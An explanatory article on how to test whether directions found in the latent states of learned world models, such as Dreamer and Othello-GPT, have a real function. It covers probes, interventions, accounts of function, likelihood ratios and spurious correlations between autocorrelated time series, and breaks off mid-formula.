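# How to tell whether structure found inside a learned world model has a function

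## World models, latent states and three readings of a pattern

A world model is a neural network trained to predict how an environment will change, usually given the actions of an agent inside it. The agent might be a robot arm, a player in a video game, or a simulated cart that has to balance a pole. The network is a long chain of arithmetic, and training on recorded experience, rather than a programmer, sets its adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Once the network predicts well enough, the agent can try out actions inside the model instead of in the real environment, where they could be expensive or dangerous.

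Nobody designs the inner workings of a trained network, so people who want to know how it makes its predictions have to search inside it for structure. They often find some, but it is harder to tell whether that structure does anything.

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the idea of an internal model to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry "working models" of the physical world in their minds. For machine learning, *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces it to an early design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a controller had an extra module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. The term "world model" is now also used for video generators, learned simulators and models that produce predictions and actions together, and Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist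 Agents*, calls its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous".

Questions about inner structure come up most directly for latent world models. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) define such a model as an encoder, which turns observations into a compact internal description, and a dynamics model, which predicts how that description changes under an action. The description is called the latent state, and it is a list of numbers that summarises the network's situation at one moment. A 64-by-64 colour image of the cart contains 12,288 numbers, while the running summary that a small world model carries from one image to the next may contain only 256.

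### How a recurrent world model works

The best-known recurrent design is Dreamer, from Google DeepMind. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe its third version, DreamerV3, which learned over 150 tasks with one configuration. Its latent state has two parts. The recurrent state $h_t$ carries memory from step to step. The stochastic state $z_t$ describes the present observation, and the network draws it at random from probabilities that it computes. Three lines give the core of the cycle at time step $t$, where $x_t$ is the new observation and $a_t$ the action:

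$$h_t = f(h_{t-1},\, z_{t-1},\, a_{t-1})$$

$$z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t,\, x_t)$$

$$a_t \sim \pi(a_t \mid h_t,\, z_t)$$

In the first line, the network computes the new recurrent state from the previous recurrent state, the previous stochastic state and the previous action. This dependence on the previous recurrent state is called recurrence, and it gives the network memory. A single image of the cart shows the angle of the pole but not how fast it is falling, and memory can supply that speed. This line does not use the new image, so $h_t$ amounts to an expectation formed before the network processes that image.

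In the second line, the encoder combines the image with $h_t$ to produce $z_t$. A separate predictor estimates $z_t$ from $h_t$ alone, and training shrinks the gap between this estimate and the encoder's output. The size of the gap at each step is a measure of the model's surprise. In the third line, the policy (Dreamer's "actor") uses both halves of the latent state to select an action.

Suppose the policy pushes the cart to the right at step 41. That push is an input to $h_{42}$, which is combined with the image at step 42 to produce $z_{42}$. The policy uses $h_{42}$ and $z_{42}$ to choose the next push, which is then an input to $h_{43}$. Every action therefore affects the recurrent state, and the policy uses that state to choose every action. This loop alone can produce correlations between states and actions. The network is also trained to reconstruct its observations and predict rewards,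 but no term in the training objective specifies what any unit of $h_t$ should represent.

Some current world models work differently. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, which predicts with a transformer. A transformer looks back over a stored sequence instead of compressing the past into one running state. Recurrent models are still convenient to study because their memory is in one place and can be very small.

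A world model can also run without new observations. The network then feeds its own prediction of the stochastic state back into the first line in place of the encoder's output, and the resulting sequence of future states is called a rollout. In one demonstration, Hafner and colleagues gave DreamerV3 five images from a video it had not seen, along with the full list of actions, and the model generated the next 45 frames. The policy also learns from rollouts, with a prediction horizon of 16 steps.

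The usual measure of the agent's performance is the return, the total reward it collects in an episode. If the cart earns one point for every step with the pole upright and keeps it up for 500 steps, the return is 500. In training, Dreamer discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.997 per step, so a point a hundred steps away counts for about 0.74 of a point now.

An agent can earn a high return even when its world model's rollouts are inaccurate. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained DreamerV3 and two other world models on three simple tasks: a pendulum, a cart with a pole, and a two-jointed arm. They then compared the latent states in each rollout with the states that the same model inferred from what actually happened. DreamerV3 and a second model, TD-MPC2, could earn high rewards while their rollouts went wrong within a few steps. The researchers also removed TD-MPC2's policy, reward predictor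 and value predictor and planned with the dynamics model alone. The versions trained on images of the pendulum and the cart then lost much of their reward, because the removed parts had been compensating for poor predictions. A structure inside a world model might therefore matter to the agent's success but do little for the accuracy of its predictions, or the reverse.

### Finding structure in a latent state

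With 256 units there are too many numbers to inspect one at a time, and the information of interest rarely sits in a single unit, so researchers look at directions. A direction is a fixed set of weights, one per unit, and the activity along it is the weighted sum of the units. For example, if a state has three units with values (2, 1, 5), the activity along the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 5 = 2.0. A subspace is a small set of directions considered together. In *Compact but Moving*, Chen and Liu (2026) worked with a subspace of four directions in a recurrent world model with 192 units. They had found in earlier research that this was the smallest subspace they tested that let them change an object's velocity in the model's predicted future by editing the state once.

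Principal components are directions ranked by how much the activity varies along them. If the first two units of the toy state rise and fall together while the third hardly moves, the first principal component is an equal mix of the first two. The directions with the most variation are not necessarily the most important. In *Reading the Room*, Aadithiyan (2026) studied a small Dreamer with a 256-unit recurrent state and found a direction that tracked the model's recent surprise. It lay at 88 degrees, almost a right angle, to the space of the top 50 principal components, so a search confined to those components would have missed it.

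Researchers look for a particular quantity by training a probe, a simple model that reads the quantity off the latent state. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) did this for world models of the Atari games Breakout and Pong, taking the true positions of the ball and paddle from the game's memory. For a transformer model called IRIS playing Breakout, a linear probe (a weighted sum of the units) recovered the ball's horizontal position with an $R^2$ of 0.85, meaning that it accounted for 85% of the variation. The same kind of probe on a random model scored −1.21, far worse than always guessing the average. The ball's position is therefore decodable from IRIS, meaning that a probe can recover it, but this doesn't show whether the network uses it. Most of this information was already present before the part of IRIS that makes the predictions, since the stage that first compresses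 each image gave 0.83.

All of these measurements depend on which trained network the researcher examines. Training starts from random weights and involves further random choices, all determined by a number called the seed. Networks trained from different seeds can balance the pole equally well while unit 17 behaves quite differently in each. Aadithiyan therefore repeated the main cart experiment with five seeds, and Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used four seeds for every combination of model, task and input type.

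### An invented finding

Suppose a researcher trains a world model with a 256-unit recurrent state to control the cart. The researcher records the state and the agent's action, which ranges from −1 (full push left) to +1 (full push right), for 1,000 time steps. Four directions in the state look the same late in training as they did early on. Activity along one of them has a correlation of 0.25 with the action.

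This example is hypothetical, but its features are common. Correlations range from −1 to 1, and a correlation of 0.25 means that the push tends somewhat to the right when activity along the direction is above average. A linear prediction of the push from this activity would account for about 6% of the push's variation. The researcher writes in a notebook that the network has a stable "action subspace".

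That note could be right. On this reading, the finding is evidence that the direction has a function. The network uses it to track what the agent is doing, and the network's predictions, or the agent's return, depend on it. This would also explain the stability, because training produced a useful arrangement early and any later change that spoiled it would have raised the prediction error.

The finding could also be a coincidence, either by chance or as a by-product. With many directions and a limited recording, a few directions will line up with the action by chance. A by-product is a pattern that is perfectly reliable but has no function. Since the action enters the recurrent state at every step, the architecture may leave a trace of it there whatever the weights are. The data can have the same effect: if the cart swings to and fro and the agent pushes in time with the swing, anything in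 the network that follows the swing will correlate with the push. Such a by-product could easily be stable as well, because it would be present early in training and nothing in training would tend to remove it.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) documents both situations. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "significant" responses because they had run many comparisons without correcting for their number. The paper reports a similar test on BERT, a language model, with random weights in place of trained ones. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some components of its activity correlated with whether the review was favourable. Correcting for the number of comparisons should remove these weak correlations. It does not remove the harder cases, which the paper describes as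 effects "large relative to chance but not relative to a randomized network", because those effects do not arise by chance.

The two kinds of coincidence and a genuine function lead to different expectations:

| If the correlation reflects | A fresh recording should show | An untrained network should show | Changing activity along the direction should |
|---|---|---|---|
| a function | a similar correlation | little or none | alter rollouts or return more than an equal change along a random direction |
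| chance | a different value, usually nearer zero | no consistent correlation | do nothing special |
| a by-product of architecture or data | a similar correlation | often one about as strong | do nothing special |

Real cases are less clear-cut than the rows. During training, a network may learn a correlate of the action that no later computation uses. That pattern would return in a fresh recording and be missing from an untrained network, just as a pattern with a function would. Only an intervention, the deliberate change to the state, could show that it has no function.

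A confabulation is a sincere, plausible explanation that was not derived from the real cause. On this reading, the correlation may be real, but the explanation implied by the phrase "action subspace" is faulty. The researcher knows that a world model needs information about actions, sees a number that fits, and supplies the purpose. If so, the researcher would have given an equally confident explanation had the direction correlated with the angle of the pole, or had someone quietly shuffled the recording, and would not have specified beforehand any result that could refute it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes the same weakness in language models' explanations of their own behaviour, where "many plausible stories can rationalize the same behavior post hoc".

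A direction can have a real function even if the explanation given for it is confabulated. The direction might help the network track the cart's speed, which rises and falls with the pushes. Intervening on it would then disturb the rollouts, but the explanation in terms of actions would still be wrong.

### Why the difference matters in practice

People read, monitor and edit world models for different purposes, and a pattern good enough for one may be useless for another. A monitor only needs a dependable signal. Aadithiyan named the surprise-tracking direction "confusion" and proposed using it to decide when an agent should stop relying on its rollouts and take a real observation. On two of three tasks, with a fixed number of observations, this rule caught more of the model's highly surprising steps than a rule based on image-reconstruction error. A threshold on the model's most recent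 surprise, which needs no probe, did about as well on the cart and slightly better on the pendulum. For monitoring, it hardly matters whether the network itself uses the direction. A by-product would work as long as the agent stays in conditions like those of the recording, but it might fail without warning once they change.

Editing requires more, because changing a by-product does not change the model's predictions. Even when a subspace does give control over the predictions, an edit made there may move into other directions as the model runs. When Chen and Liu made an edit in their four directions and let the model run, between 0.8% and 13.7% of the resulting change, depending on the trained network, still lay in those directions one step later. Between 87% and 97% of it lay in the directions to which the network's own dynamics had carried the original four. Someone who measured only the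 original subspace would have concluded that the edit had faded, when it was still affecting the predictions.

The explanation itself matters most when someone has to act on it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points to high-stakes uses of AI, where people turn to interpretability for accountability and error diagnosis. If a robot drops its load and an engineer blames a faulty "action subspace" that actually tracks speed, the engineer will repair the wrong part of the system.

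## What would count as a functional role

The phrase "action subspace" can stand for any of four claims about the cart's world model. From weakest to strongest, they are:

1. Decodability: a probe can recover the agent's push from the latent state.
2. Dependence: the network's later computation changes if activity along the direction changes.
3. Content: this happens because the direction carries the push, and not something that merely varies with the push.
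4. Success: the agent earns a higher return because of it.

Each claim can be true while the next is false.

It is easy to construct a network whose internal state contains decodable information that the network doesn't use. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, imagine a state with two halves. One half contains a good summary of the world, but the rest of the network reads only the other half. A probe would recover the summary, yet erasing it would not change the network's output. This could easily happen in practice, because a linear probe on a state with many units is flexible enough to find some simple fact about the world that the network never uses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes this kind of mistake, in which a researcher measures one quantity and makes a claim about another, from ordinary estimation error.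 Recording 10,000 more steps would measure the probe's accuracy more precisely, but it would not show whether the network uses the information the probe finds.

A direction that tracks the cart's speed, and correlates with the agent's pushes only for that reason, depends on the pushes but doesn't represent them. A gust of wind would separate speed from pushes, since it changes the speed without any push from the agent.

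Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give three conditions for saying that an internal state represents a property: the state carries information about the property, the system uses that information in its task, and the state can be wrong about the property. The third condition helps settle which property the state represents. Suppose the agent pushed left, and an experimenter sets the internal state to its usual value for a push to the right. If the state represents the push, the rollout should continue as if the agent had pushed right, whereas if it represents speed, the rollout should begin with the cart already moving at a different speed.

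A direction can have content without contributing to success. Suppose the cart has a lamp that lights up whenever the agent pushes right. To predict the next image, the world model has to predict the lamp, and it does this using a direction that encodes the push. Ablating that direction makes the model predict the lamp wrongly in every rollout, but the policy still keeps the pole up because it doesn't use the lamp.

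### Othello-GPT and the conditions against trivial cases

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg helped build Othello-GPT, the best-known test case for claims of this kind. Othello is a two-player game played on an eight-by-eight board. A legal move traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. Othello-GPT is a transformer that learned to predict the next move from lists of earlier moves, without being given the rules or a picture of the board. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) studied a version with eight layers and 25 million parameters, trained on 20 million games of random legal play. More than 99% of its predicted moves are legal, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). It also predicts legal moves in unfamiliar branches of the game, which *Mechanistic Indicators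 of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) takes as evidence against simple memorisation.

A probe can recover the whole board from the network's activity. Li and colleagues set out what else must be true before we can say that the network has learned a model of the board and uses it. They call a representation inside a network a "world model", but we call it an "inner model" here because "world model" already refers to the whole network.

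Their definition has several parts. The world $W$ is the game in progress, and an observation function $\alpha$ turns it into the network's input $X$, the list of moves. The early layers $f_1$ turn that input into an internal state $Z$, and the later layers $f_2$ turn $Z$ into the output $Y$, the predicted next move. The inner model $M$ is a simplified description of the world, in this case the contents of the 64 squares. The state $Z$ contains $M$ if there is a simple function $g$, such as a linear probe, for which

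$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi_1(w)$$

where $\varphi_1$ is the function that reads the squares off the real game $w$. In words, reading the board from the network gives the same answer as looking at the board. Both $g$ and $\varphi_1$ have to be simple. A complicated enough $g$ could work out the board from the list of moves by itself, and its success would show nothing about the network.

This only establishes decodability, and many uninteresting structures are decodable too. Li and colleagues exclude two kinds. They call an inner model "learned" only if no equally simple function could compute it from the input, and "emergent" only if no equally simple function could compute it from the output. Othello-GPT plausibly meets both conditions. A weighted sum over the list of moves can show which squares the players have used, but not who owns each one after the flips. The legal moves it predicts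 do not determine the board either, because many different boards allow exactly the same moves.

The "learned" condition is harder to meet than it looks, because a network's inputs may already contain the full state. Li and colleagues cite a theorem by Floris Takens about systems that evolve by fixed rules. If $n$ numbers describe the state of such a system, then under mild conditions $2n+1$ successive readings of a single quantity contain a smoothly distorted copy of the full state. The state of a freely moving cart and pole is described by four numbers (two positions and two speeds), so nine readings of one suitable quantity could be enough. Finding the full state inside a network that received those readings might therefore show only that the network had not discarded it.

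The remaining condition concerns use. Li and colleagues call an inner model causal if it determines some aspect $A$ of the output:

$$h(f_2(z)) = \varphi_2(g(z))$$

Here $h$ extracts that aspect, such as which moves the network treats as legal, and $\varphi_2$ predicts it from the inner model alone. The equation should also hold for edited states $z$ that no real input would produce, because otherwise a correlation alone could satisfy it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers flipped a disc on the decoded board and changed the activity to match. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board instead of the real one. Editing a single layer had some effect, but editing several worked better. Li and colleagues suggest that unedited activity from earlier moves was still passing information about the real board to the later layers.

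Othello-GPT also shows how someone could get the content slightly wrong. Researchers could edit the network's representation of the board along linear directions, but only when they coded each disc as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. The network predicts moves for both players, so "mine" switches between black and white from turn to turn. Someone who studied only black's turns could not have told the two codings apart. Their probe would have been accurate and their edits would have worked, but the label "black" would have been wrong on white's turns.

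Few networks will satisfy these equations exactly, and Li and colleagues intend them as approximations. They also allow an inner model to be local, holding in some situations and not in others. Othello-GPT qualifies only with some of this leeway, because studies found that it combines its board with brittle rules of thumb. Cao and colleagues found that the average probability it gave to illegal moves stayed low but rose over the game, reaching 7.1% by move 58. They also cite work by Keyon Vafa and colleagues on a version trained on championship games. That version could accept a move after one sequence and reject it after another that led to the same board. When the experimenters replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. Tests of decoding and of move legality under ordinary conditions had given good results and missed this weakness.

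The two conditions against triviality are a serious problem for the invented action subspace. The previous push is an input to the recurrent state, so a linear function of the input recovers it perfectly, and finding it there fails the "learned" condition. The next push is the policy's output, so if the policy counts as part of the network, finding that push in the state just before the policy acts is also unsurprising. A direction would be more interesting if it carried something harder to get from the input or output, such as how far the last few pushes have tilted the pole, which depends on the pole's angle at each push. Li and colleagues leave to future work the question of what it would take to model the effects of actions, so their criteria cover only part of what a world model like Dreamer has to do.

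### A stricter causal test

The causal condition requires only that the output follow the edited inner model. Some descriptions of a structure, such as calling it a plan, imply more. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) examines whether language models plan words before writing them. It objects to earlier work that inferred a plan whenever a probe could predict a future word from the model's present state. A probe could do the same for a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6, even though such counting needs no plan.

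One definition of planning requires a representation of a future word to have two effects. It must cause the model to produce that word later (forward planning) and to choose earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning). After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and erasing that representation may prevent "Austin" from appearing two words later. But the next word, "is", would almost certainly have come without it, so there would be no backward planning.

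Their simplest test uses sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "an" if the next word will be "accountant". They studied Qwen-3 language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and only the 14-billion model succeeded consistently. It contained features (directions that a separate network had learned to pick out) that were active for "accountant" before the article appeared. Setting such features to zero made a correct "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five made "an" more likely in sentences that the model had got wrong. When the right article was "a", neither change made much difference, because the models favour "a" anyway. The same kind of feature can have a clear role on some inputs and almost none on others, so a claim about function should specify the range of inputs it covers.

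The 4-billion and 8-billion models also had these features and responded to the same interventions, but they often still wrote "a". Their features seem to have the right content, and the later computation depends on them, but not strongly enough for the models to succeed reliably.

Hanna and Ameisen used rhyming couplets to separate the two kinds of planning. They steered models by suppressing the features for the rhyme at the end of the first line and boosting those for a different rhyme. The larger models then ended the second line with the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for ordinary rhyming without steering. But the models did little to prepare for the new rhyme in the words leading up to it. When steered towards it, they reached it about equally often whether those words were the original ones or had been written under steering. These features would satisfy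 the causal condition of Li and colleagues, since changing them changes the rhyme, but they are poor evidence of backward planning. Similarly, anyone who says that a direction in the cart model holds a "planned push" should show that changing it alters both the push several steps later and the pushes that lead up to it.

### Two accounts of function

Everything so far concerns what a finished network does. Philosophers have also argued over whether a part's history matters to its function.

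In the 1975 paper "Functional Analysis", Robert Cummins proposed the causal-role account, which holds that a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the system that contains it. The heart contributes to circulation by pumping, so pumping is its function. The investigator chooses the capacity, and critics think the account therefore counts too many things as functions. For example, the thumping of the heart also has a function relative to a doctor's ability to make a diagnosis with a stethoscope.

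Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander defended versions of the selected-effect account, on which a part's function is the effect for which selection preserved it. Hearts have the function of pumping because pumping helped earlier animals survive. Their sound did not help, so it is a by-product. The account also allows for malfunction, since a diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping and is defective because it fails to perform it.

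On the causal-role account, function doesn't depend on how a network was trained, so an exact copy assembled by accident would have all the same functions. The researcher names a capacity, such as predicting images or keeping the pole up, and intervenes on the direction to see what it contributes to that capacity.

The selected-effect account requires evidence about the training run. Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce a measure of error, called the loss, and this is the closest thing a network has to natural selection. The researcher would have to show that these adjustments built or preserved the direction because of its effect. Showing that the direction is stable is not enough, since by-products can be stable too.

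Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, developed a method that supplies some of this evidence. They wanted to know why a transformer trained only to predict the next item in a sequence learns things that have no bearing on that item. In Othello, for example, the owner of a particular square may make no difference to the moves that are legal now. They divided the training signal for each feature at each position into three parts:

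- the direct part comes from the next prediction;
- the pre-cached part comes from later predictions that look back at this position;
- the shared part bypasses the feature at this position altogether and affects it only because the network uses the same weights everywhere.

They then retrained the network with the same seed and data order, and added up how far each part had moved it towards its final representation of the squares. For squares that mattered to the next move, the direct part had a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 12.4 on their scale of influence. For squares that did not matter, the interval was −4.7 to 2.7, which shows no clear contribution. The representations of these squares came from the pre-cached part (0.6 to 3.1) and the shared part (2.9 to 9.9).

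On a selected-effect reading, the pre-cached part has a function even if it is useless at the current move, because training favoured it for its benefit to later moves. It is less clear whether the shared part has a function, because training favoured the weights for what they do at other positions, and their activity at this one may be only a by-product. A recurrent world model also reuses its weights at every step, so a direction might be active at step 41 only because the same weights are useful at step 90.

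The two accounts can disagree. Training might build a direction early and later replace it with something better, leaving a structure that has the right history but no present role. Interventions test present roles, so most interpretability research relies in practice on something like Cummins's causal-role account. History matters when someone wants to say that a part has failed. If the direction stops helping on an icy track, we can say under the causal-role account that it contributes nothing there, but calling this a malfunction requires some standard for what it was supposed to do.

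### Many explanations of one small network

Even after an intervention has shown that a structure matters, several descriptions of what it does may fit the evidence equally well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available data could determine a single value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, extend the term to explanations, calling an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets the accepted standards.

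They tested this on a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. A circuit could do this by computing "A or B" and "A and B", then checking that the first is true and the second is false. It could also compute "A and not B" and "B and not A", then check whether either is true. Both circuits produce the same outputs through different intermediate steps.

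In one search, researchers first listed the sub-networks that could compute XOR on their own, then looked for ways to interpret each unit as a logic gate that agreed with its activity. They found 85 sub-networks that made no errors, with an average of 536 valid interpretations each and 45,543 in total.

In another search, researchers started with an algorithm and looked for units whose activity could represent its intermediate steps. They tested these matches with a form of patching, replacing the units' values with values from another input and checking that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They tried only two algorithms and found a total of 159 different ways to match them to the network, with both algorithms passing the test perfectly.

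As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of interpretations found by the first method rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one, and choosing the simplest interpretation didn't narrow them to one either. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. That is mildly encouraging for world models, which have a great deal to predict, but nobody can run such a search on a network of realistic size. The researchers still found 3,209 valid sub-networks when they searched the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

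*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates two sources of this ambiguity. Sometimes the evidence is too thin to choose between explanations, as often happens with probes, and it helps to restrict the kinds of explanation allowed. In other cases the network really does contain several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour alone, and only better-targeted interventions can help. (Such backups can also hide a structure's role when someone ablates it.)

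The translation between a network's activity and an algorithm needs limits too. Geiger and colleagues discuss a theorem by Denis Sutter and colleagues. Under fairly weak assumptions, if researchers may translate the activity into the algorithm's steps in any way they like, the network counts as implementing every algorithm that gives the right outputs and is small enough to fit. This is one reason so much research allows only linear translations, which amount to looking along directions in the network's activity.

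### One true algorithm, or an answer to a question

A realist thinks there is still a fact about which algorithm the network runs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend this view in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They hold that a trained network already contains an ideal explanation of its own behaviour, made up of its internal computations, and that researchers should try to extract it. An explanation that gets the outputs right is faithful, in their sense, only to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's activity layer by layer.

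Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt Hilary Putnam's argument for believing scientific theories, which is that if our best theories were badly wrong, their success at predicting new observations would be a miracle. They apply it first to the network, which has probably picked up real structure in the world if it predicts new cases well. They then apply it to a researcher's explanation of the network. If the explanation predicts the network's activity at every layer, and the activity passes tests of representation under intervention, then the explanation has probably captured what the network is doing. They conclude that the ideal explanation is unique.

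The argument makes a stronger case that real structure exists than that it has a unique interpretation. The rival interpretations of the XOR network also agree with its internal activity, which is unsurprising because a tiny network with four combinations of inputs gives an explanation few chances to fail. A realist can reply that the standards were too lax. Méloux and colleagues themselves suggest that an explanation should also account for the parts of the network that it leaves out. It is an open question whether stricter standards would leave only one interpretation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that a realist has as much reason as anyone to care about identifiability, because even if there is one true algorithm, the evidence still has to distinguish it from the alternatives.

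That work takes a pragmatist view, on which an explanation is a simplified model for answering chosen questions about a network. Once the researcher has stated the questions, the kinds of explanation allowed and the way of measuring errors, which explanation does best is a matter of fact. If several tie, the researcher should report them all. Suppose the engineer asks whether the robot will hold its load with the direction fixed at zero. "The direction carries the action" and "the direction carries the speed" might lead to the same answer. The choice between them then wouldn't matter for that question, though it would matter if the engineer asked which sensor to replace.

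A researcher could choose questions that favour a preferred explanation. The paper concedes that its framework cannot prevent this and asks only that the choice be visible. Geiger and colleagues offer a further safeguard. They accept a permissive definition of implementing an algorithm, but they expect a good explanation to predict new cases. If a child can tell whether two shapes match and whether two faces match, we may suppose that the child has a general idea of sameness. If the child then fails with arrows, the explanation was too broad. Likewise, an account of the cart's direction developed on a flat track should predict what the direction does on a slope. This seems the most useful of the three tests because realists and pragmatists can run the same experiment.

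### How much each result should count

A result supports a claim to the extent that it would be less likely if the claim were false. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of the result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. With $F$ for "this direction has a function that helps the agent" and $E$ for the result, Bayes' rule says

$$\frac{P(F \mid E)}{P(\text{not } F \mid E)} = \frac{P(F)}{P(\text{not } F)} \times \frac{P(E \mid F)}{P(E \mid \text{not } F)}$$

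so the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 changes nothing.

Suppose the researcher with the notebook starts out 10% confident that the direction has a function, which is odds of 1 to 9. The probabilities below are invented. The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, meaning that if we already knew whether the direction had a function, the result of one test wouldn't help us predict the result of another.

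| Result | Probability if it has a function | Probability if it has none | Likelihood ratio | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity correlates with actions | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 10.5% |
| The pattern is stable across seeds | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 16% |
| The network beats a memoryless model | 0.7 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 40% |
| Ablation causes a selective loss of return | 0.6 | 0.03 | 20 | 93% |

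The correlation is almost no evidence of a function, because a direction without a function would show a correlation almost as often as a direction with one. Stability is slightly stronger evidence. The memoryless model receives the same present input but keeps nothing from earlier steps, so outperforming it is evidence against the idea that the present input alone produces the pattern.

Ablation has by far the largest ratio because its effect must be selective. Removing the direction has to lower the return by more than removing a comparable random direction does, and a direction without a function would rarely pass that test. If removing almost anything could hurt the agent, so that a direction without a function had a 20% chance of passing, the ratio would fall from 20 to 3 and the final confidence from 93% to 66%.

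If the ablation shows no selective loss, the ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.97, or about 0.41, and confidence drops from 40% to 21%, which is still twice the starting figure. In this example, a direction with a real function fails the test 40% of the time, so a failure is evidence against the claim but doesn't refute it.

The result also depends on the starting probability. A researcher who picked this direction after looking through hundreds might reasonably start at 1%, and the same four successes would then raise that to only 54%. The independence assumption is also doubtful. If the architecture produces the correlation, it will probably do so for every seed, and stability then adds little evidence. Here that makes only a small difference, since leaving stability out still gives 89% with the original starting probability.

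The 93% is confidence that the direction has a function, not that "action subspace" is the right name for it. If a direction that carries the push and one that carries the speed are equally likely to pass all four tests, the likelihood ratio between those two explanations is 1, and passing the tests doesn't help the researcher choose between them. The researcher could use the gust of wind to distinguish them. If activity along the direction changes as soon as the wind moves the cart, before the agent has had time to push back, speed becomes the better explanation.

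## Statistical tests of a correlation between latent states and actions

The researcher with the notebook measured a correlation of 0.25 over 1,000 time steps. A standard significance test gives the probability, called the p-value, that two unrelated quantities would show a correlation at least this strong by chance. By convention, a result is significant if that probability is below 5%. With 1,000 independent observations, a correlation is significant if it is above 0.062 or below -0.062. The researcher's 0.25 is about eight standard errors from zero, and unrelated quantities would show a correlation that strong in fewer than one in a hundred trillion such recordings.

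This calculation is wrong for the cart because its time steps are not independent. The pole's angle hardly changes from one step to the next, so any activity that follows the angle hardly changes either, and the agent often pushes the same way for several steps. A series whose present value helps predict its next value is called autocorrelated. If two autocorrelated series happen to be high together at step 41, they will probably still be high together at step 45, and the standard test counts this one coincidence several times.

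### Nonsense correlations

Yule (1926) described this problem in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, which compared the share of marriages that took place in the Church of England with the death rate for each year from 1866 to 1911. Both fell, and their correlation was 0.95. By the usual formula, the odds against this happening by chance were many millions to one. Yule thought the correlation was a fluke that would disappear in a much longer record, though he imagined an enthusiast attributing both declines to the progress of science. If Yule was right, the formula greatly understated the probability of such a correlation arising by chance.

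He showed why with two identical waves, one a quarter of a cycle behind the other. Over a full cycle, their correlation is zero. Over a tenth of a cycle, both are almost straight lines, so their correlation is usually close to +1 or −1. A short recording of a cart drifting slowly along its track can produce a misleading correlation for the same reason.

Yule also ran sampling experiments in which he calculated the correlation in each of 600 pairs of unrelated series, each ten numbers long. When the numbers were independent, the correlations had a standard deviation of 0.32, as the formula predicted. When each series was a running total of random numbers, the standard deviation rose to 0.51. For still smoother series, in which the changes were autocorrelated, more than a third of the correlations were stronger than 0.9.

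A longer recording does not always make chance correlations smaller. A random walk is a running total of random steps. Ernst, Shepp and Wyner proved in *Yule's "Nonsense Correlation" Solved!* that the correlation between two unrelated random walks has a standard deviation of nearly 0.5 in the limit of long series. In their simulations with 10,000 steps, the middle 95% of correlations ran from −0.83 to 0.83. A unit in a recurrent state would behave much like a random walk if it added up its inputs and forgot very little.

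Economists took up the problem in the 1970s and 1980s (Johansen, 2007, *Correlation, regression, and cointegration of nonstationary economic time series*). Neuroscientists, whose data look more like a latent state, paid it less attention. Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, simulated ten neurons whose activity drifted slowly over 200 trials, along with an unrelated behavioural variable. A regression predicting the behaviour from the neurons was significant under the standard test in all 1,000 simulations. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes a satirical study by Guido Meijer in which 70% of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with cryptocurrency prices.

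Harris proposes a stricter definition, under which two series are correlated only if the relationship holds across repeats of the whole experiment, with the same prediction weights each time. Neuroscientists can rarely record from exactly the same neurons again, but a researcher can freeze a trained world model's weights and run it through as many new episodes as computing resources allow.

### Effective sample size

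A simple correction replaces the number of time steps with the number of independent observations that would be equally informative. It applies to first-order autoregressive series, in which each value is a fixed fraction of the previous one plus fresh noise. Let $a$ be the correlation between latent activity at one step and at the next, and let $b$ be the same quantity for the agent's pushes. Values $k$ steps apart then have correlations of $a^k$ and $b^k$. If the two series are unrelated and $T$ steps long, the variance of the correlation between them is approximately

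$$\mathrm{Var}(r) \approx \frac{1}{T}\left(1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} a^k b^k\right) = \frac{1}{T}\cdot\frac{1+ab}{1-ab}$$

For independent observations the variance would be $1/T$. The effective sample size is therefore

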